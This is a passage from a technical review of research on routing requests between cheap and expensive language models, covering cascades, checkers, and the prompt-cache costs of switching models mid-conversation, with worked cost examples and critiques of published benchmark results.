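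"Length reversal" is their name for sending questions that need long answers to cheaper models. Harder questions tend to need longer answers, so a router that responded to difficulty would send those questions to more expensive models instead. Five of the 14 commercial settings showed the reversal clearly. It saves money because a short answer from an expensive model costs little but counts as much towards accuracy as a long one. In their test, giving Opus 5 the fifth of questions with the shortest answers scored only 1.6 points less than giving it the hardest fifth, and cost 1.5% as much.

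That saves money for a developer whose requests all matter equally. But if the long jobs are the valuable ones, as they often are in programming, the benchmark score rises while the router sends the valuable work to the weaker model.

Most of the commercial routers also sent nearly all the questions from a given data set to one model, regardless of difficulty. Kassem and colleagues found the same pattern in a RouteLLM router, which sent even one-step sums to GPT-4o. The routers also often had too many models to choose from. OrcaRouter used 96 different models for the 800 questions. Wang and colleagues calculated that even a router given each question's true difficulty would gain at most one point from having more than two models.

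Their own router avoids all of these faults, but it didn't beat the random mix either. At three price levels it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower, within the margin of error. It used the same two models as the control, which are so close in accuracy that there was very little to gain by choosing between them.

### How much of the gap to the oracle is real

Comparing routers with an oracle makes them look worse than they are, because the oracle chooses a model after the results are known and so benefits from luck. If two models each independently have a 50% chance of solving a problem, no router can do better than 50%, since neither model is the better choice in advance. An oracle that can choose between one attempt from each model succeeds 75% of the time.

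Lu and colleagues checked for luck that varies from run to run by running all nine models ten times on their 5,000 test questions and counting a model as correct on a question if most of its answers were. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which leaves about 93% of the gap between the oracle and the router if the router's accuracy is held the same. Agarwal and colleagues had likewise found that most tool calls gave the same result each time, so this kind of luck seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

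Running a model repeatedly doesn't reveal a lucky guess if the model makes the same guess every time. The 20 small models in *LLMRouterBench* show how large this effect might be. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the best of them scored 59%, but their oracle scored 97%. GPT-5 scored 84% on the same questions. It is hard to believe that, for nearly every question, at least one of these small models knew the answer, including for most of those GPT-5 got wrong. Twenty models guessing at random would give at least one right answer to a question more than 99% of the time.

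The gap also depends on how answers are graded. Lu and colleagues allow partial credit, and about two-thirds of their test questions are reading comprehension or open question answering. When answers are scored by how many words they share with a reference answer, the oracle gets the highest of nine scores, which may belong to the model whose wording happened to be closest. The gap was 15.6 points on these questions and 6.5 on maths questions. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, changing how MMLU answers were graded moved the measured gap by 13 points.

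Some of the gap between the best single model and the oracle is probably real, though. In *LLMRouterBench*, the best large model fixed 35% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench, while the oracle fixed 66%. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is very unlikely to fix a bug by guessing. Agents sometimes fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, so luck could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

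Old or easy benchmarks don't seem to fully explain the plateau. RouterBench uses GPT-4-era models and is mostly multiple-choice, so it may not reflect how today's models behave, but the plateau also appears on Nine-by-30k, whose models are much newer. The commercial routers also did badly against models released in summer 2026. When Lu and colleagues looked only at requests that at least half of the models could answer, the gap to the oracle shrank to between 3 and 6 points, as one would expect when most choices are right, but the leading routers remained close together.

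### Equal accuracy for less money

A router that only matches the best single model is still useful if it costs less. In *LLMRouterBench*, Avengers-Pro matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less, a much better result than its small lead in accuracy. Saving money is also easier than beating the best model, because the router only has to identify requests that a cheaper model can handle, and there are usually plenty of those.

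The published savings are somewhat optimistic. The researchers tested 101 settings and used the test results to find the cheapest one that still matched GPT-5, which gave the 31.7% figure. A developer has to choose a setting in advance, and may pick one that costs more or performs worse. The figure also leaves out the work of collecting training data and updating the router whenever the pool of models changes.

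How much a router saves depends on which single model it is compared with. In the comparison with GPT-5, Avengers-Pro could use a cheap model that scored ten points lower than GPT-5 but did better on some data sets. In the comparison with Gemini 3.7 Flash, there was hardly anything to save. A developer who already uses a cheap model nearly as good as the best one has most of the benefit that a router could offer.

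## Starting with the cheap model and escalating

All the routers described so far choose a model before any model has tried the task, but the request often doesn't show how hard the task is. In a *cascade*, the weak model attempts the task first, something checks the result, and the system *escalates* the task to the strong model if the check fails. Judging an answer is usually easier than predicting how good it will be, but the developer pays for two attempts at every task that escalates.

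### FrugalGPT and what came after it

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early cascade of language models, which called up to three models in sequence. After each answer, a small trained encoder scored how likely the answer was to be right. If the score cleared a threshold, the system returned that answer. Otherwise, it called the next model. The system learned the sequence and the thresholds from labelled examples.

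One test was to determine from a financial headline which way the price of gold had moved. The learned cascade started with GPT-J, a very cheap model, and accepted its answer only if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it tried a mid-priced model, and finally GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. Matching the best single model's accuracy cost 98% less on the headlines, 73% less on a legal classification task and 59% less on reading comprehension.

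The 98% figure is still cited, but it dates from March 2023, when GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens. No developer would now pick any of the 12 models in the study. The task behind it was also unusually favourable, with four possible answers and thousands of labelled examples of exactly the same kind.

Gains are much smaller in newer tests. In *LLMRouterBench*, FrugalGPT's method did slightly worse than a random mix at equal cost. In *RLCascadeRouter*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the method on the same benchmark with a larger budget, and it scored 66.4% against GPT-5's 65.1% at almost the same cost. Their own system replaces the fixed order of models with a trained policy that decides, after each answer, whether to stop or call any untried model.

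*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of scoring an answer. The best two-model cascades beat the best single model affordable on the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. This comparison slightly favors cascades, because a single model often leaves part of the budget unspent, and a random mix of models would use it. Allowing a third model didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points, so two models are probably enough.

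### What a cascade costs

The result depends on how often each model succeeds, how often the checker is wrong, what a check costs and how many tasks escalate. In the running example, the weak model succeeds on 70% of tasks at $0.10 and the strong one on 90% at $0.50. Add a checker that costs $0.02 per answer and accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tasks:

- The weak model gets 700 right and 300 wrong.
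- The checker accepts 665 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones.
- The other 275 tasks escalate, including 35 that the weak model had got right.
- The strong model solves 75% of those 275, or about 206.

That makes 871 correct answers. The weak attempts and checks cost $120, and the strong model's attempts cost $137.50. So the cascade succeeds on about 87% of tasks at $0.26 each. The strong model alone succeeds on 90% at $0.50 each, and a random mix that also costs $0.26 per task succeeds on 78%.

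In general, if *w* is the weak model's success rate, *a* and *b* are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the checker accepts, and *s* is the strong model's success rate on the tasks that reach it, then

- share escalated, *e* = *w* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *b*)
- success rate = *w* × *a* + *e* × *s*
- cost = weak attempt + check + *e* × strong attempt

The easiest mistake is to use the strong model's overall success rate for *s*. Escalated tasks are harder than average, so the example uses 75%. Using the overall rate of 90% would give the cascade a success rate of 91%, making it look better than the strong model alone.

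Per thousand tasks, the strong model gets about 29 more right than the cascade and costs $242.50 more, or about $8.40 for each extra correct answer. The cascade is the better choice unless an extra correct answer is worth more than that.

The table shows results for other checkers, again assuming that the strong model solves 75% of the tasks that reach it. That figure is probably a little low for the strict checker, which escalates more easy tasks.

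| Checker | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Escalated | Success | Cost | Random mix at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $0.02 | 95% | 20% | 27.5% | 87.1% | $0.26 | 77.9% |
| Lenient, $0.02 | 95% | 55% | 17.0% | 79.3% | $0.21 | 75.3% |
| Strict, $0.10 | 85% | 5% | 39.0% | 88.8% | $0.40 | 84.8% |

A checker that can't tell right answers from wrong ones is worse than no checker. If it escalated 27.5% of tasks at random, the cascade would succeed on 75.5% of all tasks, fewer than the random mix, because in the mix there is no weak attempt to pay for on tasks that go to the strong model.

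Checks also have to be cheap. At 26 cents per check, the cascade costs as much as using the strong model for everything. At $60 an hour, 26 cents pays for about 16 seconds of a person's time, so the checker nearly always has to be software.

### What can do the checking

The most reliable checker is a program that runs the answer. Hudes (2026), in *Escalate on Failure*, gave a model running on a single workstation 225 programming exercises, each with tests. The model had up to ten quick tries per exercise and received the test output after each failure. It solved 205 exercises, 196 of them within three tries.

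Hudes then switched the same model into reasoning mode after two to four failed tries, and it solved between 215 and 222 exercises. With a second model for the last two tries, the total was 219. So the strong model in a cascade can be the weak model with more thinking. Hudes tuned the schedule on the same exercises and ran the baseline only once, but all 14 escalation runs beat that baseline.

In that experiment, success meant passing the tests, so the checker couldn't be wrong. Tests in real projects miss things, and many tasks have no tests at all. The usual substitute is another language model, which also makes mistakes.

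Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how often a checker accepts wrong answers. They had small open-weight models solve maths problems and asked an OpenAI model whether each solution was right, without showing it the correct answer. On school maths, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. A better model makes more convincing mistakes, so a checker that works today may miss a larger share of them when the developer upgrades the weak model.

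A stronger checker catches more wrong answers but can raise costs by escalating more questions. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of one model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of the questions when only 39% of the answers were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a developer can't have both a checker that accepts few wrong answers and a low cost, which seems too strong because even a perfect checker would have escalated 39% of the questions. Most of the extra cost came from using a weak model that failed too often for the job.

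The system also records wrong answers as passes when the checker accepts them. In the running example, 60 of the 725 recorded passes are wrong. Rajput and colleagues saw this in a cascade whose small model they kept retraining on its rejected answers. The error rate estimated by the checker stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Even without retraining, the true rate was about 13%. The only remedy is to have someone independently grade a sample of accepted answers.

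A model can also check its own work. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that researchers have found self-checking unreliable for repairing answers or estimating confidence. But in a system called AutoMix, a small model grades its own answer after seeing a few examples, and these grades were good enough for deciding when to escalate. Other systems have models write tests for their own code. These tests catch slips, but a model that has misread the request will probably write tests for the wrong thing.

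### Failures that models share

Another cheap check is to ask several models and accept the answer if they agree. This works only if models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

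*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a lower figure, about 60%, for pairs of models on a large collection of benchmarks. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Agreement was only about two percentage points higher when both models came from the same developer, so choosing a checker from a different company won't help much.

The weak and strong models can also fail on the same tasks, and escalating those tasks doesn't help. In the running example, the loss is limited because the strong model fails on only 100 tasks in 1,000. Even if all 100 were among the 275 that escalate, the cascade would still succeed on 84%. On jobs where the strong model fails a third of the time, the loss could be much larger.

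A good confidence score doesn't solve this by itself. Bouchard simulated scores that were equally good at predicting whether the current model was right. When the scores reflected only that model's own mistakes, adding a third model improved accuracy on four of five benchmarks. When they also reflected how hard a question was for all the models, the gain disappeared, because the cascade kept escalating questions that the later models got wrong too.

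### Delay, and actions nobody can undo

In the running example, more than a quarter of users wait for the weak model's attempt, a check and the strong model's attempt. An application that displays text as the model writes it has to hold back the weak model's answer until it passes the check, or risk replacing text the user has already read. Hudes's escalation runs solved more exercises than the baseline, but the median time to a passing solution rose from 10.3 seconds to between 10.9 and 14.8 seconds.

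A system can throw away a bad draft, but it can't take back an email it has sent or a stock order that has gone through. It has to check actions like these before they take effect, or have the weak model work on a copy that the system can reset.

In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) let a weak open-weight model start each task on a desktop computer. At every step, their software compares the model's internal activations with those from its past successes and failures. If they look too much like the failures, Claude Opus 5 takes over. With one of the four weak models they tried, the system completed 73.7% of tasks at $0.41 each. Opus 5 alone completed 72.9% at about $0.51 each, so the mixed system was 19% cheaper. Random routing at $0.41 completed about nine percentage points fewer tasks than the mixed system.

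That is a good result, but Opus 5 takes over the desktop as the weak model left it, with any files it deleted still missing. The signal also predicts whether the weak model will fail, not whether Opus 5 would do better, so it can escalate tasks that are too hard for both.

### SWE-Router: judging an attempt before it finishes

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, also look at unfinished work, but only once, early on, and on software bugs. The system works in three steps:

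1. The weak model works on the bug for a few turns, mostly finding the relevant files and isolating the failure.
2. A trained model reads the bug report and this partial trajectory, and estimates the chance that the weak model will eventually fix the bug.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the weak model carries on. Otherwise the strong model starts again from the original report.

Son and colleagues restart the task with the strong model because it may pick up the weak model's mistakes if it reads its reasoning. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) supports this choice. When a strong model continued a weak model's full conversation, it recovered less than half of the quality gap between the two.

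The trained model is a coding model with seven billion parameters. Its training data included about 1,700 attempts by each weak model to fix artificially planted bugs, and attempts at 400 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing in open-source projects. Each attempt had a label for whether the fix passed the project's tests.

The argument for waiting rests on a theorem that extra information can't make an ideal router worse. Suppose half the tasks in the running example are easy and half are hard. Both models succeed on 95% of the easy tasks, but on the hard ones the weak model succeeds 45% of the time and the strong model 85%. The averages are still 70% and 90%. Suppose also that a correct answer is worth $1.50.

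If a router can't distinguish the hard half of the tasks from the easy half, using the strong model raises the expected success rate by 20 percentage points. That gain is worth 30 cents per task but costs an extra 40 cents, so the router always uses the weak model, for a net value of $0.95 per task. A router that can distinguish them sends only the hard half to the strong model, where the gain is worth 60 cents per task. It succeeds on 90% of tasks at an average cost of $0.30, for a net value of $1.05 per task. If the information about difficulty had been useless, the router could have ignored it and lost nothing.

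The theorem leaves out the cost of collecting the information, although a few turns of a cheap model cost little. It also assumes an ideal router, and extra information can make a real router's choices worse.

Son and colleagues measure success with a score called Route-AUC. They vary the threshold and plot the share of bugs fixed against the cost, rescale both axes so that using only the weak model is 0 and using only the strong model is 1, and take the area under the curve. Matching the strong model at the weak model's price scores 1. A router that assigns bugs at random follows the diagonal and so scores 0.5, although they say that chance scores 0. Their results fit 0.5 better, since routers whose predictions were barely better than guessing scored about that.

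The table compares SWE-Router after three exploratory turns with the best router that used only the bug report. The strong model was Gemini 3 Pro throughout.

| Test | Weak model | Best report-only router | SWE-Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 mini | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.627 | 0.750 |
| Planted bugs | GPT-5 mini | 0.626 | 0.547 |
| Planted bugs | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.555 | 0.547 |

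On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Router gained at least 12 points of Route-AUC over the strongest baseline with each weak model, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek. Only 100 of the 500 bugs were new to the trained model. Across all 500, Gemini, the stronger model, fixed about 15 more bugs per hundred than GPT-5 mini and eight more than DeepSeek. If those gaps held for the 100 new bugs, SWE-Router's gains amount to only about two extra bugs fixed with GPT-5 mini and one with DeepSeek, averaged over the range of budgets.

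The extra turns also failed to help on the planted bugs, which came from codebases the trained model hadn't seen. They made routing worse with GPT-5 mini and no better with DeepSeek. Even on SWE-bench Verified, the trained model was slightly worse at predicting the weak model's success when it had seen three turns than when it had only the report. It is plausible that early turns reveal how hard a bug is, but this test is too small to establish it.

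Son and colleagues also treated each model's cost as the same for every bug, using averages of about 3 cents for GPT-5 mini and 78 cents for Gemini. Agents generally use more tokens on harder bugs, so the escalated bugs probably cost more than average. A flat price also hides the effect of the prompt cache. At these prices, letting GPT-5 mini finish costs almost nothing, so stopping it early is most useful when no test could judge the finished work, or when the weak model is much closer in price to the strong one.

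### Learning from the results

A cascade checks the cheap model's answer to decide whether to escalate the current task. The result of that check can also help a router choose better on later tasks, which is the idea behind *Agent-as-a-Router*. Its benchmark, CodeRouterBench, has about 10,000 coding tasks with scored answers from eight models. Most of the tasks are short and fall into nine types, such as bug fixing and writing tests.

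The first experiment measured how much past results improve routing. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick a model for each of 2,919 test tasks. When the prompt only described the eight models, its picks scored 41.4% on average, below the 43.8% for using Claude Opus 4.6 every time. When the prompt also gave each model's past scores on each type of task, the average rose to 47.7%, a relative gain of 15.3%.

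Most of that gain came from the table of scores. A fixed rule that picked the best model for each type got 47.5%. Sonnet also chose poorly without the table. Qwen3.5-Plus reached 46.9% with only the descriptions, so past scores would probably have helped it much less.

For each new task, the full system, ACRouter, looks up the ten most similar past tasks, as a nearest-neighbour router does. A small fine-tuned model and some fixed rules then vote on which model to use. Once the chosen model has answered, a verifier scores the result, and the system stores the score and the cost for future use.

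ACRouter's verifier needs something it can test. It checks whether the code parses, runs it in an isolated environment, tries any tests it finds in the request, and can have a language model judge the answer. If it passes a bad answer, ACRouter records a success and becomes more likely to choose the same model for similar tasks. ACRouter gets feedback only on the model it picked, so it can miss a better one that it rarely tries.

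On the short tasks, ACRouter scored 50.0% for $13.21, while the fixed rule scored 47.5% for $12.89. The oracle scored 57.0%, so ACRouter closed about a quarter of the gap between the rule and the oracle. The costs are based on public token prices and leave out caching.

The researchers also tested longer agent tasks, which none of the routers had trained on. Several simple trained routers solved between 9% and 21% of them, worse than choosing a model at random (31%). ACRouter solved 62.5%, and Opus 4.6 alone solved 57.1%. These results are the study's best evidence for learning on the job, since the fixed records didn't help on these tasks.

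But in a later run, GPT-5.4 alone solved 75% of these tasks for $41, while ACRouter had spent $53. The two runs may not cover exactly the same tasks, because the study reports 176 tasks but the earlier percentages fit a total of 112. ACRouter's result also seems to predate the later GPT-5.4 run, so the router may have had access to a worse version of the model. Even so, the gap is large, and a developer who had tested GPT-5.4 on this kind of work would have had no reason to use the router.

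## What it costs to switch models during a task

Switchcraft picks a model before every call an agent makes, and a cascade such as LEASH hands a desktop task to another model partway through. When either one changes models mid-conversation, the new model has to read everything the old one had read, which in a long session can cost more than the cheaper model saves.

### Why a new model has to start again

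A language model computes a set of numbers for every token it processes and uses them each time it generates another token. The prompt cache stores these numbers. They depend on the model's parameters, so no other model can use them, not even one from the same company. The numbers for each token also depend on all the tokens before it, so the cache works only when a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one.

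On an ordinary turn, the only new input is the latest tool result. The provider stores its processing of that text too, and this *cache write* often costs a little more than ordinary input.

After a switch, the provider has nothing stored for the new model, so the developer pays full price to process and store the whole conversation. The next turn is cheap again if the same model handles it.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns users about this, and the software asks them to confirm a switch if it would lose them a cache. Some switches are easy to miss. Under the opusplan setting, every move into or out of plan mode changes the model. A skill (a saved set of instructions) can specify its own model, which the session uses for one turn before switching back. Fast mode and standard speed have separate caches. On most models, each effort level also has its own cache, but on the newest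 Claude models, users with an API key or a subscription can change the effort and keep the cache.

Caches also expire. Anthropic keeps one for five minutes after its last use, or for an hour at a higher write price. While another model is working, nothing reads the old model's cache, so it can expire.

### A worked example

Suppose a conversation has reached 100,000 tokens and each turn adds 500. The prices below are illustrative and assume that a cache write costs 1.25 times the input price.

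| Price per million tokens | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Cached read | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Cache write | $6.25 | $1.25 |
| Output | $25.00 | $5.00 |

If the strong model continues, rereading the context from its cache costs 5 cents and writing the output costs 1.25 cents, for a total of 6.25 cents. If the weak model takes over, processing and storing the context costs 12.5 cents and the output costs 0.25 cents, for a total of 12.75 cents. Switching about doubles the cost of the turn, even though each of the weak model's prices is a fifth of the strong model's. Each later turn costs only 1.25 cents because the weak model can then read the context from its own cache.

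| Turns after the switch | Strong model stays | Weak model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0625 | $0.1275 |
| 2 | $0.1250 | $0.1400 |
| 3 | $0.1875 | $0.1525 |
| 10 | $0.6250 | $0.2400 |

So the switch pays for itself on the third turn. This assumes that the conversation doesn't grow and that the weak model needs no more turns than the strong one would have.

They also assume short outputs. A one-turn switch would break even if the weak model wrote 3,750 tokens in that turn, because its cheaper output would then offset the cost of rereading the context. A turn with a lot of thinking can easily be that long.

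Switching back to the strong model costs little if its cache hasn't expired, because it only has to process the text added since its last turn. If the cache has expired, rereading the context costs $0.625 instead of $0.05, and the round trip saves money only if the weak model handled at least 14 turns.

Cache expiry can also be a reason to switch, because switching no longer gives up the savings from the strong model's cache. If a developer comes back from lunch after that cache has expired, the strong model's next turn costs about 64 cents, compared with 13 cents for the weak model.

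At real prices, a switch can take much longer to pay for itself. At Anthropic's November rates, Sonnet 5.5's input price is half of Opus 5.5's but ten times Opus's price for rereading cached text. In the same 100,000-token conversation, a switch from Opus to Sonnet takes 16 turns to pay for itself, compared with nine turns at 30,000 tokens. With opusplan, a short coding phase after a long planning discussion could therefore cost more on Sonnet than on Opus.

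### Switching for a single turn

Many published estimates of routing savings ignore the cache. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) calculated the effect of this omission using 600 published runs of coding agents. Two open-weight models each ran in two agent programs, and the median run length ranged from 60 to 134 turns across the four combinations. The published records contain no token counts, so Kumar rebuilt each request from the messages and simulated the cache.

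In the simulation, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Charging the normal input price for all of them, as a flat price table does, overstated the cost of a run by about 7.1 times on average. The error grew with run length, from 5.3 times for runs under 40 turns to 8 times for runs over 130.

These figures are for a cache that almost never fails. If it worked 90% as well, the overstatement would fall to a factor of 4, and at 50%, to about 1.5. Even these smaller errors matter for routing, because a flat price exaggerates the cost of the strong model that a router is supposed to improve on.

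Kumar shows that handing one turn to a weak model and then returning to the strong one saves money only if the weak model's input price is below the strong model's cached-read price. In the worked example, the weak model's input price is $1.00 and the strong model's cached-read price is $0.50, so the switch loses money even though the weak model's list price is 80% lower.

When Kumar set the weak model's input price at 5% of the strong model's and cached reads at 10%, the condition held. Routing every turn with a tool result over 200 tokens to the weak model saved 14.7%. Routing only turns with results over 5,000 tokens saved 0.4%, because there were so few of them.

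The condition leaves out the saving on output, so it is too strict for turns with long outputs. It also uses the standard input price, so it is slightly too lenient when a provider charges extra for cache writes.

At current prices, whether a switch saves money can depend on the length of the prompt. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens, less than the $0.20 that Anthropic charges for cached reads on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so switching to Haiku for one turn can save money immediately. Once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, Haiku's price rises to $0.50, and the same switch costs more on input than staying on Opus or Fable. A router that compares only headline prices would miss this change.

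### Handing over a small piece instead

Delegation avoids most of this cost because the weak model reads only one piece, such as a long test log, instead of the whole conversation, and returns a short result. The strong model's cache stays intact, and the conversation is shorter on every later turn because the full log never enters it.

Each of Anthropic's subagents starts its own conversation with its own instructions, so its first request reads nothing from the main conversation's cache but leaves that cache intact. The main conversation gains only the request to the subagent and the reply.

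If the weak model in the worked example reduces a 20,000-token log to 1,000 tokens, reading the log and writing the summary costs 2.5 cents. Each later turn with the strong model then costs 0.95 cents less, because it has 19,000 fewer tokens to reread, so delegation pays for itself after three more turns.

Kumar gives the general rule for when this pays:

- turns remaining > weak model's input price ÷ strong model's cached-read price

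At the example's prices, the answer is two turns in the limiting case where the summary is so short that it costs nothing to write. The size of the log doesn't affect this answer, because a larger log raises the cost of delegating and the saving in the same proportion.

The rule seems too cautious because it includes only the cost of later rereadings. Keeping the log out of the strong model's input also saves the cost of processing it the first time, which would have been about 12 cents in the example, several times the price of the summary.

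Even so, Kumar found little to gain from delegating tool results in these runs. The median result was 118 to 286 tokens, and the huge logs that people use to justify delegation were roughly the top 1% of results by size. Delegating nearly every result saved 11% to 19% of the total cost. Delegating only the largest saved almost nothing, and it raised the cost in two of the four combinations of model and agent program. If the simulation follows the rule and leaves out the first reading, the true savings are somewhat larger.

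Truncating the long results without using a model saved as much as delegating them, to within 0.17 percentage points. Kumar didn't test whether the agents would still have finished their tasks, and a summary may keep important information that truncation would lose.

The number of turns on its own accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 4% for the average size of a tool result. This is partly arithmetic, since the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its turns. Still, switching to a weak model could save less than expected if it needs more turns to finish the task.

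### Evidence that switching can pay

Other measurements are much kinder to routers that choose on every turn. Agarwal and colleagues replayed parts of multi-turn conversations from their Switchcraft tests, giving every model its own cache and using published cached-read prices, which are 90% below the normal input price for OpenAI's models. They compared three ways of using the same router:

| Policy | Correct | Cost per million turns |
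|---|---|---|
| Choose a model on every turn | 73.6% | $4,068 |
| Keep the current model while the router expects it to succeed | 74.0% | $4,364 |
| Choose once, on the first turn | 67.9% | $3,288 |

Keeping the current model to protect its cache cost 7.3% more than choosing a model every turn, with practically the same accuracy. An expensive model reading from its cache can still cost more than a cheap one reading the whole conversation without a cache. Choosing a model only once saved 19.2% but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, so each extra correct turn from choosing every turn cost about 1.4 cents.

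The replay shows that choosing a model at every turn is a good way to use Switchcraft, but not that switching beats the best single model. That would require comparison with a conversation that stays on one fixed model, such as GPT-5.3-chat, from start to finish, which the replay doesn't include.

LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* reports that a router with caching cost less than one fixed model with caching in every test. The savings were 68.7% on 30,769 simulated general chats, 46% on 1,011 simulated developer chats, 44% to 50% on 81 tasks from a routing benchmark, and 37.4% on 95 real agent sessions.

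LiteLLM's explanation is that switching away from a model doesn't delete its cache. In its live traffic, conversations returned to a model they had used earlier 4,684 times. The cache was still there in 97.4% of those cases with a five-minute lifetime and in 99.3% with a one-hour lifetime. In the worked example, the 2.6% chance that the strong model's cache is gone adds an average of only 1.5 cents to the cost of switching back.

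LiteLLM sells the router, and these figures measure cost but not quality. Much of the saving must come simply from using cheaper models, and a developer could get that part by moving everything to a cheap model. Still, the figures show that cache losses needn't wipe out the savings from cheaper models.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TwinRouterBench*, measure both cost and success. Their live test uses 100 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and a router chooses a model before every call. They add up the actual charges, including cache reads and writes.

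| Policy | Bugs fixed, of 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 throughout | 74 | $54.73 |
| Trained router | 75 | $25.66 |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 75 | $55.61 |
| Rule-based router | 73 | $172.56 |

The trained router fixed as many bugs as Opus 4.6 at 53.1% lower cost, even though it switched models often. It is a simple classifier that uses the latest request and a few facts about the conversation, such as its number of messages. The rule-based version of the same router cost more than three times as much as Opus alone. Repeated cache writes on expensive models may be part of the reason, since a write on the benchmark's most expensive tier costs 12.5 times as much as a cached read.

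Yang and colleagues made their training data by taking successful runs by a strong model, giving one step at a time to a cheaper model, and rerunning the task. They accepted the cheaper model for a step only if the task still succeeded without taking more calls. This produced 970 labelled steps across five kinds of work, of which only 170 needed the top tier.

The test's 100 bugs come from two projects, 82 of them from Django, and are not a random sample. The same organisation publishes both the benchmark and the winning router. The comparison also includes no cheaper single model, so a developer can't tell whether one would have fixed as many bugs for even less money.

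### Why the measurements disagree

The calculations disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about the cache. Kumar charges the weak model for the whole conversation every time it takes a turn. Agarwal et al. and LiteLLM let each model keep its own cache, so a model that has already worked on the conversation only has to process what was added since its last turn.

In the worked example, if the weak model last took a turn 5,000 tokens ago and its cache is still warm, it can read the other 95,000 tokens for about a cent and process the 5,000 new ones for 0.6 cents. With output, the turn costs 1.8 cents, compared with 6.25 cents for staying on the strong model. Switching is expensive when the next model is new to the conversation or its cache has expired.

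Price gaps explain some of the rest. In Agarwal and colleagues' pool, rereading cached text costs $0.25 per million tokens with GPT-5.4, while reading it for the first time costs $0.05 with GPT-5-nano and $0.20 with GPT-5.4-nano. Kumar's condition holds for both nano models, so switching to either from GPT-5.4 saves money from the first turn. The condition does not hold for the models in the worked example or for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

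Switching models costs less in a short conversation because the new model has little to reread. LiteLLM's savings fell from 68.7% in general chats to 37.4% in the agent sessions, which averaged 86 calls each. Agarwal and colleagues expect reusing a cache to be more worthwhile in longer sessions, but only 69 of their 9,746 test requests came from conversations of nine turns or more.

A badly configured router can add more cost than any of these differences. LiteLLM found that routing with caching switched off cost about four times as much as using one fixed model with caching. Caching can also be lost by accident. Claude Code marks the parts of each request that should be cached, and if a gateway removes those marks, Anthropic bills the whole conversation at the uncached price on every turn. A company that spreads its traffic over several servers or accounts also has to send each conversation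 back to the one that holds its cache.

### What else a switch loses

Money is the easiest loss to calculate, but the new model also takes over a conversation that it didn't write and can't see in full. Providers usually leave thinking tokens out of the response, so another company's model gets the old model's actions and results without the reasons for them. Some providers pass reasoning from one turn to the next, but in a form that only their own service can read.

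Models also use tools differently. Some edit a file by writing a patch, others by specifying the text to replace. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every model the same simple agent program. Commercial tools often tailor their software to each model instead, and Cursor says it spends weeks adapting its agent software to each model's strengths and quirks. A model that takes over partway through a task may have to continue from a conversation full of tool calls in another model's style.

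Context limits can prevent a switch. *MTRouter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) routed between six models with limits ranging from 131,000 tokens for Kimi-K2 to a million for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A 200,000-token session fits within GPT-5's limit of 400,000, but it would have to be shortened before moving to Kimi-K2.

### Continuing another model's conversation

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of taking over a conversation from another model. They had one model write all but the last turn and another write the last turn, then compared the result with how the second model did when it wrote every turn itself. They tried all pairs of nine models, with 200 conversations from each of two tests.

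One test is a series of questions about a passage. The other is three turns of instructions that accumulate, such as required keywords and length limits, and is scored on whether the last answer follows them all. On the instruction test, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Across both tests, 34 of the 144 switches changed the score by a statistically significant amount at the 95% level, when about seven would be expected to do so by chance.

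Many of the changes were improvements. GPT-5-nano did 13 points better on the instructions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns, apparently because it copied Sonnet's careful format. Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse when it took over from GPT-5-nano. DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse on the passage questions after GPT-5-nano, even though the passage was still in the conversation. Khraishi and colleagues think that models sometimes stay consistent with earlier answers instead of checking the text again.

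Switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference on the passage questions, which suggests that models from one family share conventions. But on the instructions, GPT-5-nano gained about 10 points when it followed either of the larger GPT-5 models. Before allowing a switch between two models, a developer can replay old conversations through the new one and see whether the answers change.

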